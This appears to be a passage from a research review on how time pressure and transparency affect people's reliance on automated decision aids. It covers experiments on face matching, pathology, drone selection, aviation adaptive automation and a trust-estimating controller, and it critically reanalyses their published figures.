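Following advice more often under time pressure is a problem if people also accept more bad advice. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested whether they do in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. The 129 participants judged whether two photographs, which disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds, showed the same person. They gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

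| Viewing time | First answers correct | Final answers correct | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

Participants changed their answers about 20% more often after 2 seconds than after 10, but their first answers were also wrong about 15% more often (calculated from the study's published averages), so the system had more mistakes to correct. As Hua and colleagues acknowledge, a shorter look gave people more opportunities to change their minds, so the increase may be a poor measure of how willing they were to defer. All three groups of final answers were also far less accurate than the system alone, so participants rejected many correct verdicts even after seeing the faces for only two seconds.

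The system made two errors in each block of 26 pairs. These errors led participants to abandon a correct first answer in 138 of 774 trials (18%). Accuracy on these pairs fell by 44% of its initial level after a 2-second look and by 31% after a 10-second look. That difference could be due to chance, and two errors per block are too few to rule out a real effect. Participants adopted the system's error more often when they had called their first answer a guess (33% of those trials) than when they had been definite (6.7%).

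*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found that errors may be larger when people follow automated advice under time pressure. In the study, 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. Half of the images in each round had a 10-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

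AI advice reduced the average error of the estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with one. To see when the advice did harm, Rosbach and colleagues used a clinical cutoff of 25% tumour cells. In 38 of 560 cases, someone whose first estimate was on the correct side of the cutoff moved to the wrong side by following the AI's advice. In 29 cases, someone moved from the wrong side to the correct one by following it.

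These harmful changes occurred 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but the average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. This suggests that hurried people moved further towards bad advice, although 19 cases in each condition are too few to be confident.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far people moved towards the AI in general. If someone's first estimate is I, the AI's is A and the final one is F, the weight given to the advice is

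|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|).

A person who starts at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% scores 0.5. The average score rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. However, the formula ignores the direction of the change. Someone who starts at 40%, ignores the AI's 60% and happens to say 30% two weeks later scores 0.25. If haste makes people's estimates less consistent, their scores could rise even if they give the AI no more weight. In a regression that accounted for direction, people also gave the AI more weight with the countdown (0.48) than without it (0.41), which makes a real effect more likely.

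In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024), people accepted or rejected automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. They made less accurate decisions about the advice with 12 seconds than with 25, even when the automation was more transparent. In *PaperTrail* (2026), a study of a tool for checking an AI's answers to research questions, over half of the participants mentioned lack of time as an obstacle. One said, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

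Time pressure does not always increase compliance. In a bachelor's thesis, *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, Voorter (2026) found that a time limit made no difference to how often 71 people followed advice in a game about trusting another player with money. This is weak evidence because the timed rounds always came second, so practice could have hidden an effect. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, cites an experiment in which people were more likely to switch from their first decision to the AI's when they had more time.

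Whether advice comes before or after people decide may explain some of this conflict. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people under time pressure were quicker and over-relied on the AI more when its advice came before their own decision than when they got other kinds of help. People who see advice first can save time by accepting it, whereas people who have already decided can save time by keeping their answer. Hua's participants decided first, but they had unlimited time to respond once the photographs had gone, so changing their answer did not make them late.

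### Accepting advice and handing over a task

These experiments do not necessarily contradict a reluctance to hand over control, because accepting advice is different from handing over a task. A person who accepts advice settles one decision, often with a single keypress, and can reject the next recommendation, while handing over a task takes planning, set-up and continued checking.

A wish to save time could therefore make the same person more likely to follow automated advice and less likely to hand over control. Accepting a recommendation already on the screen is usually quicker than working out the answer, but when the automation is off, carrying on by hand may be quicker at first than switching it on, as in the invented example of a growing backlog.

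Accepting advice also leaves the final decision with the person, so a control premium should do little to discourage it. But people may feel less responsible for a decision that is still formally theirs. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, asked 36 military cadets and officers to decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated their responsibility at 75.2 without AI advice and 69.1 with it. They also felt slightly less responsible when they had 4 seconds to decide than when they had 15 (70.8 against 73.3). Salatino and colleagues report no effect of time pressure or AI advice on how often participants attacked, and do not report how often participants followed the advice.

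If planning and set-up deter busy people from handing over a task, they should be more willing to do it when the system suggests which task to hand over and needs only a click. Aviators who accepted such prompts gave higher workload ratings, which fits this idea, though the prompts appeared only after performance had dropped. Accepting a prompt meant both following the system's advice and handing over the task, so losing control of the task did not seem to deter busy aviators.

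Ranes and colleagues recorded both delegation and compliance with prompts in the same aviators, which comes close to a direct comparison of the two. Compliance, unlike delegation, did not clearly depend on the task. This makes sense if a prompt saves people the work of choosing what to hand over. But they reported a link with workload only for compliance, and they did not randomly assign aviators to work with or without prompts. Their study therefore can't show whether a heavier workload makes people accept more prompts while delegating less on their own.

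*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment in which 16 people matched missiles to missions by hand or asked a computer to produce a plan. They had five minutes, but in the high-pressure version, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again. The odds of making more calls to the automation were twice as high in this version.

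Participants in the high-pressure version had to make two plans instead of one, so they might have called on the automation more often even if they were no more willing to use it for each plan. The result therefore may not mean that time pressure encourages delegation as well as compliance. Some participants refused to use the automation because they thought they could do better by hand, and most of them said that learning to use it was not worth the effort. The best performer under high pressure let the automation make a new plan and then improved it by reassigning a pair of missiles.

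Several participants later told Boussemart and colleagues that they should have used the automation when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. A prompt at that moment might have helped them.

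## Experiments on how much an automated aid should explain

People in a hurry often follow automated advice, which hurts them when the advice is bad. An aid that showed how it reached its recommendation might help them tell good advice from bad, but understanding the explanation takes time, which they are short of. Researchers have studied this problem mainly by giving people more and less transparent versions of the same aid.

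### Three levels of transparency

Many of these experiments use a model that Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It is based on situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in a task, what that means and what will happen next. The model applies these three parts to the information an automated system displays about itself. A Level 1 display shows what the system is doing or proposing, and its goal. Level 2 adds the reasoning behind that action or proposal, and Level 3 adds the predicted outcome and how uncertain it is.

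An invented mission shows the difference. An operator has to send one of two drones to search an area, a task similar to one that a research group at the University of Western Australia has used in many experiments. Lower scores are better on all three criteria. Rain on Drone 1's route will add 8 minutes to its journey.

| | Weight | Drone 1 | Drone 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to arrive | 45% | 20, or 28 with the rain | 26 |
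| Ease of being spotted | 45% | 30 | 24 |
| Fuel used | 10% | 25 | 28 |

Once the rain is included, Drone 2 is better on arrival time and on avoiding detection, which together carry 90% of the weight. The aid therefore recommends Drone 2.

| Level | What the aid shows |
|---|---|
| 1: what it is doing | Send Drone 2. Arriving early and staying hidden matter most on this mission. |
| 2: why | Drone 2 is better on arrival time and harder to spot. Drone 1 is better on fuel. The comparison includes the rain on Drone 1's route. |
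| 3: what it expects | The rain will delay Drone 1 until minute 28, and Drone 2 will arrive at minute 26. The delay could be a minute shorter or longer, which would not change the choice. |

Suppose the aid fails to account for the rain. It scores Drone 1 at 20 minutes, counts it as better on arrival time and fuel (55% of the weight), and wrongly recommends it. An operator who sees only Level 1 would have to redo the whole comparison to find the mistake. With all three levels, the operator could see rain on Drone 1's route on the map and notice that the aid's calculation leaves it out. But the same display would show Drone 1 scoring better on two of the three criteria, which makes the wrong recommendation more convincing to someone who doesn't check the map.

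### More information in less time

*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, by Tatasciore and Loft, is the most direct test of whether transparency can make up for a lack of time. Participants saw a map with two uncrewed vehicles and had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an aid's advice about which to send. The aid was sometimes wrong. Its less transparent display showed how much weight it gave each criterion. The more transparent display also marked which vehicle the aid rated better on each criterion, and used bar charts to show its calculated scores and the conditions it had taken into account.

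The 12-second limit made participants less accurate and raised the workload they reported. With the more transparent display, they used the advice more accurately, trusted the aid more and found it easier to use, but the display did not reduce the harm done by the shorter time limit.

The shorter limit was tight. In a later experiment with this task and a 25-second limit, people took about 11 or 12 seconds on average to reach a correct decision, so a 12-second limit would have cut many decisions short.

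Transparency helped but did not offset time pressure, and these findings are compatible. People can do better with the more transparent display and still lose as much accuracy when time is short. The invented figures below illustrate this using sensitivity (d′), a measure of how well people tell good advice from bad.

| | 25 seconds | 12 seconds | Loss from time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less transparent | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
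| More transparent, no protection | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| More transparent, with protection | 2.3 | 2.2 | 0.1 |

Tatasciore and Loft's results resemble the first two rows. In that pattern, a designer should still give hurried operators the more transparent display, because 1.9 is better than 1.6, but should not expect it to make up for the lack of time.

Protection is also harder to detect than a general benefit. The general benefit is the average of two differences, one at each time limit, and protection is the gap between them. If the four averages are independent and equally precise, the estimate of protection is twice as uncertain, so a study needs about four times as many people to detect an effect of the same size. Failing to detect protection therefore doesn't rule out a small effect.

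Tatasciore and Loft interpret their result as a sign that time pressure affects how people process the extra information. That is plausible, but it may not fully explain the result. Participants also had to read the map and compare the weights, and they would do both worse with less time even if they understood the aid's display perfectly.

In one experiment, 34 nautical navigators interpreted the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The displays had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs. More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their mental workload. Complex traffic increased their workload and slowed their understanding at every level of transparency.

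The navigators also took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning, a delay that workload ratings alone would not have shown. The delay hardly matters to a navigator with minutes to spare, but one with only a few seconds might have to act before finishing the explanation.

### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

A person can use advice badly by rejecting it when it is right or by accepting it when it is wrong, and transparency seems to help much more with the former. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students 200 missions each, with 25 seconds per mission and an aid that was right 75% of the time. Each student did half of the missions with each display. These are the results for the 64 students who saw no information about the aid's confidence:

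| | Less transparent | More transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Bad advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.6 | 4.3 |

These figures imply that students chose the right vehicle on about 82% of missions with the less transparent display and 86% with the more transparent one. In 20 practice missions without the aid, they had been right 84% of the time and taken about 14 seconds per mission. The less transparent aid seems to have saved them time without making them more accurate, although they had also had more practice by then. Accepting every recommendation would have made them right only 75% of the time, so checking was worthwhile.

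With the more transparent display, students' sensitivity to the difference between good and bad advice rose from 1.79 to 2.18. That change alone would have led them to accept more good advice and reject more bad advice, but they also became more willing to agree with the aid, which cancelled out the improvement in rejecting bad advice. They still accepted about 27% of the aid's wrong recommendations. More transparency was a clear gain where every mission counted equally, but it would do little for an operator mainly concerned with a rare and serious error.

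*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) combined six of the group's experiments with the task and found the same pattern. On average, people with the more transparent display accepted more good advice, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the aid more, but did not reject significantly more bad advice. In the two newest experiments, the display did not clearly improve sensitivity overall. In the last of these, it made no difference for people who used it in their first 50 missions but a clear difference for those who used it in their last 50. People may need practice before a more transparent display helps them.

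The 2024 experiment also tested a much shorter explanation. About half of the students saw whether the aid was "somewhat" confident in its advice (right 60% of the time) or "highly" confident (right 90% of the time). This rating takes almost no time to read, but showing it had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust.

Students did use the labels. When the aid was highly confident, they accepted 91% of its good advice and rejected 64% of its bad advice, compared with 87% and 74% when it was somewhat confident. They were right to agree more readily when the aid was more confident, but this could improve their choices only slightly. According to signal detection theory, a person with a sensitivity of 2, about the average here, can choose correctly on at most 87% of these missions without the labels and 89% with them. The labels therefore added little in this task, but they might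 add more where the aid's reliability varies more widely.

### Reliable and unreliable aids

An explanation should be most useful when people cannot rely on the aid's record alone. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 193 people used an aid that was right either 65% or 90% of the time. Participants had up to 60 seconds for each mission, and had to choose a vehicle and say whether the aid's information was accurate. Both versions of the display marked which vehicle was better on each criterion and gave the final scores, but the more transparent one also showed how the aid had arrived at those scores.

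With the less transparent display, participants correctly accepted the aid's advice less often when the aid was unreliable. With the more transparent display, they did about equally well whether or not the aid was reliable. Seeing the calculation seems to have let them judge each recommendation on its merits, rather than reject good advice just because the aid had often been wrong.

Even with the more transparent display, participants still accepted some bad advice. They rejected 76% of the bad advice from the unreliable aid but only 65% from the reliable one. They probably checked the reliable aid less, which can be sensible because each check is less likely to find an error. These percentages are imprecise, since the reliable aid made errors on only 12 of the 120 missions and its advice was still correct on some of those.

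Participants took an average of 13.5 seconds to make a correct decision with the more transparent display and 18 seconds with the less transparent one. In this task, the extra information replaced some mental arithmetic, so it saved more time than it took to read. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that their results were better than some earlier ones because they used symbols and charts, while other researchers had mostly used text.

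In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) directly measured how often participants checked an automated aid's advice. Participants could verify the advice with a calculator, but lost some money each time they did. They checked more, and rejected more bad advice, when a wrong decision would cost them more. When the aid was more transparent, they checked less, but their decisions were no more accurate and their workload was no lower.

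Checking less can be reasonable if the display lets people get the same accuracy without paying for the calculator, which saves them money. But if people check less because the explanation looks convincing, they may miss an error that the calculator would have exposed. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from average accuracy. They would need to see whether people skip the calculator mainly when the display already gives them enough to verify the advice.

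Telling people to be careful doesn't seem to help. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), some participants received a message whenever their trust in the aid was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not improve their accuracy or increase the benefit of transparency.

Removing the recommendation also has a drawback. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff and colleagues varied how much extra information people received and whether they were given a recommended vehicle. People were better at spotting inaccurate information when they had no recommendation, which suggests that they examined it more closely. But they decided faster and more accurately with a recommendation, and the extra information significantly improved their choices only when they had one.

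### Power plants and the wider evidence

More transparency doesn't always help experienced operators either. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. In the first two, the displays showed what the automation was doing next to the components it controlled, and operators also had more detailed displays and spoken messages. Operators found the work less complex and responded faster to faults. In the second experiment, they also reported better situation awareness when the messages explained what had failed and why, but not when the messages reported only what had failed.

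In the third experiment, one automated system ran the start-up of the whole plant. Two additional displays showed its past and current actions, the step it was working on and any alerts. The displays made no clear difference to operators' workload, awareness or success in reaching their goals. Operators who had them detected fewer deviations in the plant and made fewer checks of their own, possibly because watching the automation left them less attention for the plant. But this experiment also changed the type of automation and the operators' role, so comparing it with the earlier ones doesn't show that separate displays caused the poorer results.

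van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, including these. They found promising effects on awareness and performance where people responded to an automated proposal or supervised automation and could step in. The evidence was weaker where people only watched. A later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises, found a large average improvement in accuracy and a medium one in speed. It also found that people depended more on automation when it was more transparent, as the drone experiments would lead one to expect.

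Workload rose with more transparency in only two of the 17 experiments in the review. In one, people looked at the display for longer when it contained more symbols. In the other, added text raised NASA-TLX scores, mainly for physical demand, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading. This is encouraging, but some studies had as few as ten participants and could easily have missed an increase. Twelve of the 17 also used people who were not experts in the work. Experiments that leave people with attention to spare also cannot show how the same display would affect someone who is already overloaded.

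### When other work leaves no time to read

*The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding*, a master's thesis by Lehman (2019), reports one of the few experiments to test whether an explanation makes people hand over a continuing task. The experiment kept 61 students busy by having them steer with a joystick, as in the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, while looking for tanks in images of terrain. They had 15 seconds for each image. An aid recommended "Tank Present" or "Tank Absent" and was right 60% of the time for some students and 90% for others.

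The images came in blocks of five, and a single click on "Delegate Task" gave the aid every remaining decision in the block. The aid showed its recommendation either alone or with two or four lines of explanation. A typical explanation was that the aid had analysed traffic patterns and found them similar to hostile ones.

Neither more explanation nor a more reliable aid led students to hand over the task more often. Only 26 of the 61 students ever did so. Twenty-two ran out of time on at least one image, although they could have avoided this with one click. One student never delegated because "it felt like giving up". Another refused to leave lives to a computer that was wrong 10% of the time, but this is a good reason only if the student expected to be wrong less often.

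Lehman sees this as a bias towards keeping personal control, which earlier researchers had also observed. However, 32 students said they had used the aid's recommendations while still making the decisions themselves. They could get most of the aid's help by looking at its advice and clicking once, so they had less to gain from delegating than if keeping control had meant doing all the work. Those with the 60% aid also had good reason to keep the task, since students judged about 79% of the images correctly on average. The reluctance of students with the 90% aid is harder to explain, because handing over the task would have let them concentrate on steering.

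Some students found the two tasks overwhelming. One spent about three seconds searching each quarter of an image, which left three seconds for both steering and reading the explanation. Lehman suggests that many read only the recommendation. If so, the experiment does not show that they understood the explanation and were unmoved by it. It also does not show that the longer explanations caused the overload, since the students were already busy with the images and the steering.

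One analysis found that trust fell as the amount of explanation rose. But it compared trust ratings from different blocks of the session, using the seventh for the longest explanation, the eleventh for the shorter one and the ninth for no explanation. Trust also changed as the session went on, so this is weak evidence that the longer explanations reduced it.

### What makes an explanation usable

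An explanation's relevance to the decision seems to matter more than its length. In the drone task, people could compare each condition in the aid's calculation with the map and find the one it had missed. A tank spotter who read that traffic patterns looked hostile still had to search the image, because the sentence didn't show where the tank was. Even a student with plenty of time would have gained little from four such lines, though they might have made the aid seem thorough.

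Format probably matters too. A bar chart lets someone compare two scores at a glance, while reading the same figures in a paragraph takes their eyes off other visual tasks. The nuclear operators did well with information placed beside the relevant component, which fits this idea. But most of the evidence comes from comparing different experiments, which also differed in their tasks, participants and explanation content.

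The drone experiments also don't isolate the effect of the amount of information. Their most transparent display added the aid's calculations, but it also outlined the better score on each criterion in green. Someone in a hurry could count the outlines and ignore the reasons. That would explain why the experiments found faster decisions and more agreement with the aid, but no improvement in catching its errors. The calculations probably contributed something, because participants in the 2023 experiment also got better at judging whether the aid's information was accurate when they accepted good advice. An experiment could test this by removing the outlines and keeping the calculations.

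Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which transparency did not offset the harm done by having to do other tasks at the same time. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), more transparency improved the accuracy of people who were good at keeping their attention on what matters, but not of those who were less good at it. Overload might also keep someone who normally copes well from benefiting from transparency, though comparing different people does not show that it would.

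A single experiment could separate the effects of relevance, format and workload. Participants would receive the same facts about each drone as either text or a chart. Some facts would expose the aid's errors, and others would be accurate but no help in spotting errors. Participants would make half of their decisions while steering with a joystick. If reading time is the main obstacle to rejecting bad advice, the chart should help most during steering. If the obstacle is that people do not look for errors, neither format should help.

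### From one recommendation to a continuing task

Most of this evidence concerns whether people accept a single recommendation. The participants were usually students who had learned the task that day, and in the drone experiments they had nothing else to do. Participants also made the final decision every time. Few studies combine transparency with a handover of control. Lehman's does, and so does *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), which studied Army aviators.

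A person deciding whether to hand over a continuing task needs different information from one deciding whether to accept advice. An operator considering advice about a drone needs to know whether the aid has compared two drones correctly. An operator considering whether to hand over the steering in the task battery needs to know how well the automation will steer for the next few minutes, which situations it can't handle and how it will signal that the operator needs to step in. An explanation of its latest correction to the joystick would not provide this information. The improvements in the drone task may therefore not carry over to handovers, even when the operator has time to read.

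Handing over a task is also supposed to free the operator's attention. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that automation usually cannot save people mental work if they have to follow everything it is doing and why. Miller proposes that the delegation should determine what the automation communicates. For example, an operator who tells the automation to keep both fuel tanks near 2,000 units already knows its goal and doesn't need a commentary on each pump. A warning that a pump has failed and one tank will be empty in two minutes would be enough to bring the operator back to the task.

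## Adjusting explanation and handover to the operator's workload

An operator's workload can change from one minute to the next, and a busy operator may not read information that would help at a quieter time. A system that could estimate workload might show less information at busy moments, suggest a handover, or take over a task without waiting for permission. Whether this helps depends on how accurate the estimate is and how operators respond when a machine changes their display or work.

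### Testing the display and the handover together

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl and colleagues varied how much people saw of the automation and who decided on handovers. Twenty-four US Army aviators, averaging about 2,590 flight hours, completed four ten-minute blocks of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, which involves four simultaneous tasks. They saw an extra panel about the automation in two blocks and only its switches in the other two. With each display, handovers were voluntary in one block and forced in the other.

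Measuring workload as it happens is difficult, so the researchers calculated it instead. A modelling program scored the workload of each of 192 combinations of task demands, based on how much the demands interfere with each other. Because the researchers had scripted every event, the software could calculate the score for the previous ten seconds and project it five seconds ahead. Events in a real cockpit aren't scripted, so the experiment tests how people react to handovers timed this way, not whether a working system could time them.

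When the score rose above an upper limit, the software picked the job whose removal would reduce workload most. In a voluntary block, the switch for that job turned red, and the aviator could automate the job or ignore the suggestion. In a forced block, the software automated the job, and the aviator could not refuse or take it back. When the score fell below a lower limit, the software suggested that the aviator take a job back or, in a forced block, returned it.

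"Voluntary" handovers in this experiment were usually responses to a prompt, so it provides little evidence about unprompted delegation. The panel showed the estimated workload and the two limits, and let pilots change some of the handover rules. Pilots could therefore see why the software prompted a handover, but not how well the automation would do the task.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and made multitasking less efficient, and that aviators understood and anticipated events better without it. They also conclude that voluntary handovers improved aviators' understanding and trust. They recommend hiding the panel by default, letting aviators approve each handover, and offering explanations on demand or during training. They would keep forced handovers for emergencies, such as avoiding a collision.

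### Checking the advice against the scores

The study's published averages do not support hiding the panel. They are easy to misread because the researchers put a minus sign in front of any measure on which a high score is good, so that high numbers would mean high workload. The table below gives the averages without those minus signs.

| | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
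|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Lights score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Steering score | 79.0 | 79.7 | 79.3 | 79.9 |
| Fuel score | 77.5 | 82.7 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Workload rating during the block (1 to 10) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
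| NASA-TLX rating afterwards (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Time under automation | 6% | 15% | 14% | 9% |

Of the ten workload measures, only multitasking efficiency and the lights score changed significantly with the panel, and both improved. Neither workload rating differed significantly.

The comprehension and projection scores come from questions that aviators answered while the simulation was frozen and the screen was white. One comprehension question asked which jobs the automation had done at any point in the last round, and one projection question asked how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt. Vogl and colleagues write that both comprehension and projection were better without the panel. Their table supports this for comprehension, but it shows that projection was much better with the panel.

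The signs in a later step, a discriminant analysis, may explain the mismatch. This method adds up several weighted measures to get a single score that separates two conditions as well as possible. On the workload measures, the blocks without the panel scored higher. Multitasking efficiency had the largest weight, +5.50, and Vogl and colleagues took a high score to mean efficient multitasking.

However, if the efficiency values still had their minus signs at this step, a positive weight would give high scores to inefficient multitasking. With the minus signs, the values average −0.63 in the blocks without the panel and about −0.80 in those with it, so this measure would raise the score of the blocks without the panel, which matches the reported result. Without the minus signs, it would lower their score. Pupil size also had a positive weight, and the researchers did not reverse this measure.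 Because pupils tend to widen with mental effort, a high score is unlikely to indicate low strain.

The same problem is easier to see in the awareness measures, because the researchers reversed none of them. Projection had a weight of −2.03 and comprehension +1.28. The blocks without the panel again scored higher, which is what worse projection and better comprehension would produce.

Before this step, the researchers combined the workload measures into principal components, which are weighted sums whose signs are arbitrary. An overall test on these components found a significant effect of the panel. This result shows that the panel changed something, but the original measures are needed to show whether workload rose or fell.

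All this is an interpretation of the published table, not a correction by Vogl and colleagues. The table itself could contain a mistake, but swapped column headings alone would not reconcile it with the text. Switching the blocks with and without the panel would make the multitasking and projection results agree with the text, but the comprehension results would then contradict it.

The case for hiding the panel is weakest when handovers are voluntary, which is the arrangement Vogl and colleagues recommend. In the blocks with voluntary handovers, hiding the panel raised comprehension by only 0.03 and lowered projection by 0.18 and multitasking efficiency by 0.19.

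The benefits of showing it are uncertain too. The panel accounted for 92% of the variation in multitasking efficiency that remained after excluding steady differences between aviators and the effects of the handover method. This effect is remarkably large given that the steering and fuel scores hardly changed, and it may partly reflect how the software calculates efficiency. The projection result may also be narrow. If the panel displayed the five-second forecast, it could have helped aviators answer questions about the next few seconds without helping them plan further ahead. Because the panel offered both information and settings, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

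### Whether keeping control cost the aviators anything

The evidence for voluntary handovers is stronger. Radio scores were 14 points higher with voluntary than with forced handovers when the panel was hidden, and 36 points higher when it was visible. None of the other workload measures differed significantly between the two methods. A radio message takes time to hear and enter, so a forced handover partway through one might have made aviators lose the message, but the averages don't show whether this happened.

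Comprehension was also higher with voluntary handovers. This may be partly due to the questions, since people can more easily remember which jobs the automation did if they flipped the switches themselves. But knowledge of the current state of the displays was somewhat lower with voluntary handovers (0.51 and 0.60, against 0.62 and 0.66).

The evidence on trust comes mainly from where the aviators looked. While the fuel task was automated, they spent 18% of their viewing time on it in forced blocks without the panel and 33% with the panel. In voluntary blocks, the figures were 12% and 14%. Vogl and colleagues interpret the extra looking as a sign of distrust, but it could also be a sensible response to losing a task unexpectedly. The aviators' own ratings of the automation did not differ significantly.

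In the voluntary blocks, the automation was on for only 15% of the time without the panel and 9% with it. In the forced blocks, where the software applied its own workload rule, the figures were 6% and 14%, respectively. On average, then, aviators used the automation about as much as the rule would have made them use it (12% against 10%), so their low use does not necessarily show reluctance. Use varied widely between aviators, however. In the voluntary blocks without the panel, the standard deviation was 28 percentage points around a mean of 15%, so a few aviators must have used the automation heavily while many hardly used it.

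The aviators do not seem to have performed any worse when they kept control than when the software decided. Their four job scores add up to 291 and 303 out of 400 in the voluntary blocks, and 268 and 265 in the forced ones.

The answer changes if aviators are compared with full automation. Vogl and colleagues set the automation to score about 80% on the lights, radio and fuel and 85% on the steering, for a total of 325. Aviators in the voluntary blocks fell short of that total by 22 to 34 points, or roughly 6% to 9% of the maximum. Automating everything except the fuel might have been better still, because aviators already scored around 80 on the fuel while they had three other tasks to do.

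This estimate assumes that the automation met its targets, that all four jobs were equally important, and that aviators could have left all the automation on. Aviators may also have had little reason to try for a high score, since those on leave received $200 for completing the study. The disadvantage of keeping control was clearer for Lehman's students, some of whom ran out of time.

*Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019) describes an experiment in which operators did better with an assigned, fixed level of automation than with a level they chose themselves. It advises designers that the amount of control people want may differ from the amount they need.

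This seems to conflict with the aviators' results, but the aviators may have suffered from the interruptions rather than the lack of choice. The forced handovers repeatedly took jobs away and gave them back, while a fixed level stays the same throughout a task. An experiment could test this explanation by adding blocks in which the experimenter automates one job from start to finish.

### A controller that estimates trust and workload

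A system can also change what the person sees without changing who does the work. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a controller that estimates the person's trust and workload and uses those estimates to set the level of transparency for each decision.

Online participants searched 15 simulated buildings as fast as they could, with a robot scouting each one first. Half the buildings contained gunmen. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but participants wearing light armour lost another 20 seconds if they met gunmen. The robot's recommendation was right 70% of the time. At low transparency, participants saw only whether the robot had detected gunmen and which armour it recommended. Medium transparency added a bar showing the level of danger the robot had sensed, and high transparency also added seven thermal images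 from inside the building.

The controller uses a partially observable Markov decision process. Unlike in Kirlik's model of the autopilot, the state is hidden, so the controller has to infer it from behaviour.

| Part of the model | Contents |
|---|---|
| States | Trust (low or high) and workload (low or high) |
| Actions | The robot's recommendation, whether its previous one was right, and the transparency level |
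| Observations | Whether the person follows the recommendation, and how long they take to respond |
| Reward | A penalty for seconds spent searching or recovering, and another for seconds spent deciding |

Of the three parts of an action, the controller can choose only the transparency level. Akash and colleagues used data from 196 people to estimate how each action changes trust and workload. The controller starts with a probability b(s) for each state s. After taking action a and observing behaviour o, it calculates a new probability for each state s′:

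b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum accounts for how the action tends to change the person's state. The first factor then gives more weight to states that fit what the person did, and the controller rescales the results so they add up to 1.

For example, the model starts with an 87% probability that trust is high. In the model, people with high trust reject a recommendation about 2% of the time, while those with low trust reject it more than 99% of the time. Ignoring any change caused by the action, one rejection would cut the probability of high trust from 87% to about 13%.

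"Trust" in this model is therefore almost equivalent to having just followed the robot. A careful person who trusts the robot but sees a gunman in a thermal image would count as distrustful. The workload estimate has a similar weakness because it depends entirely on response time, which averages about 0.7 seconds in the low-workload state and 3 seconds in the high-workload state. Someone who takes time to study seven images will look overloaded even if they find the task easy.

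The total reward is

R = ζ × (decision reward) + (1 − ζ) × (response-time reward),

where ζ sets the importance of a good decision relative to a quick one. Both rewards are negative numbers of seconds. The decision reward is −3 for light armour in a safe building, −23 for light armour when there are gunmen, and −7 for heavy armour.

These penalties limit how long the extra information is worth reading. When the robot reports no gunmen, there is still a 30% chance that it is wrong, so light armour takes an average of 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds, compared with 7 for heavy armour. Someone who knew only the robot's accuracy should therefore wear heavy armour at every building. Always following the robot would average 8 seconds per building, and always knowing the truth would average 5. Even perfectly informative images could save no more than 2 seconds per building compared with always wearing heavy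 armour, or 3 seconds compared with following the robot.

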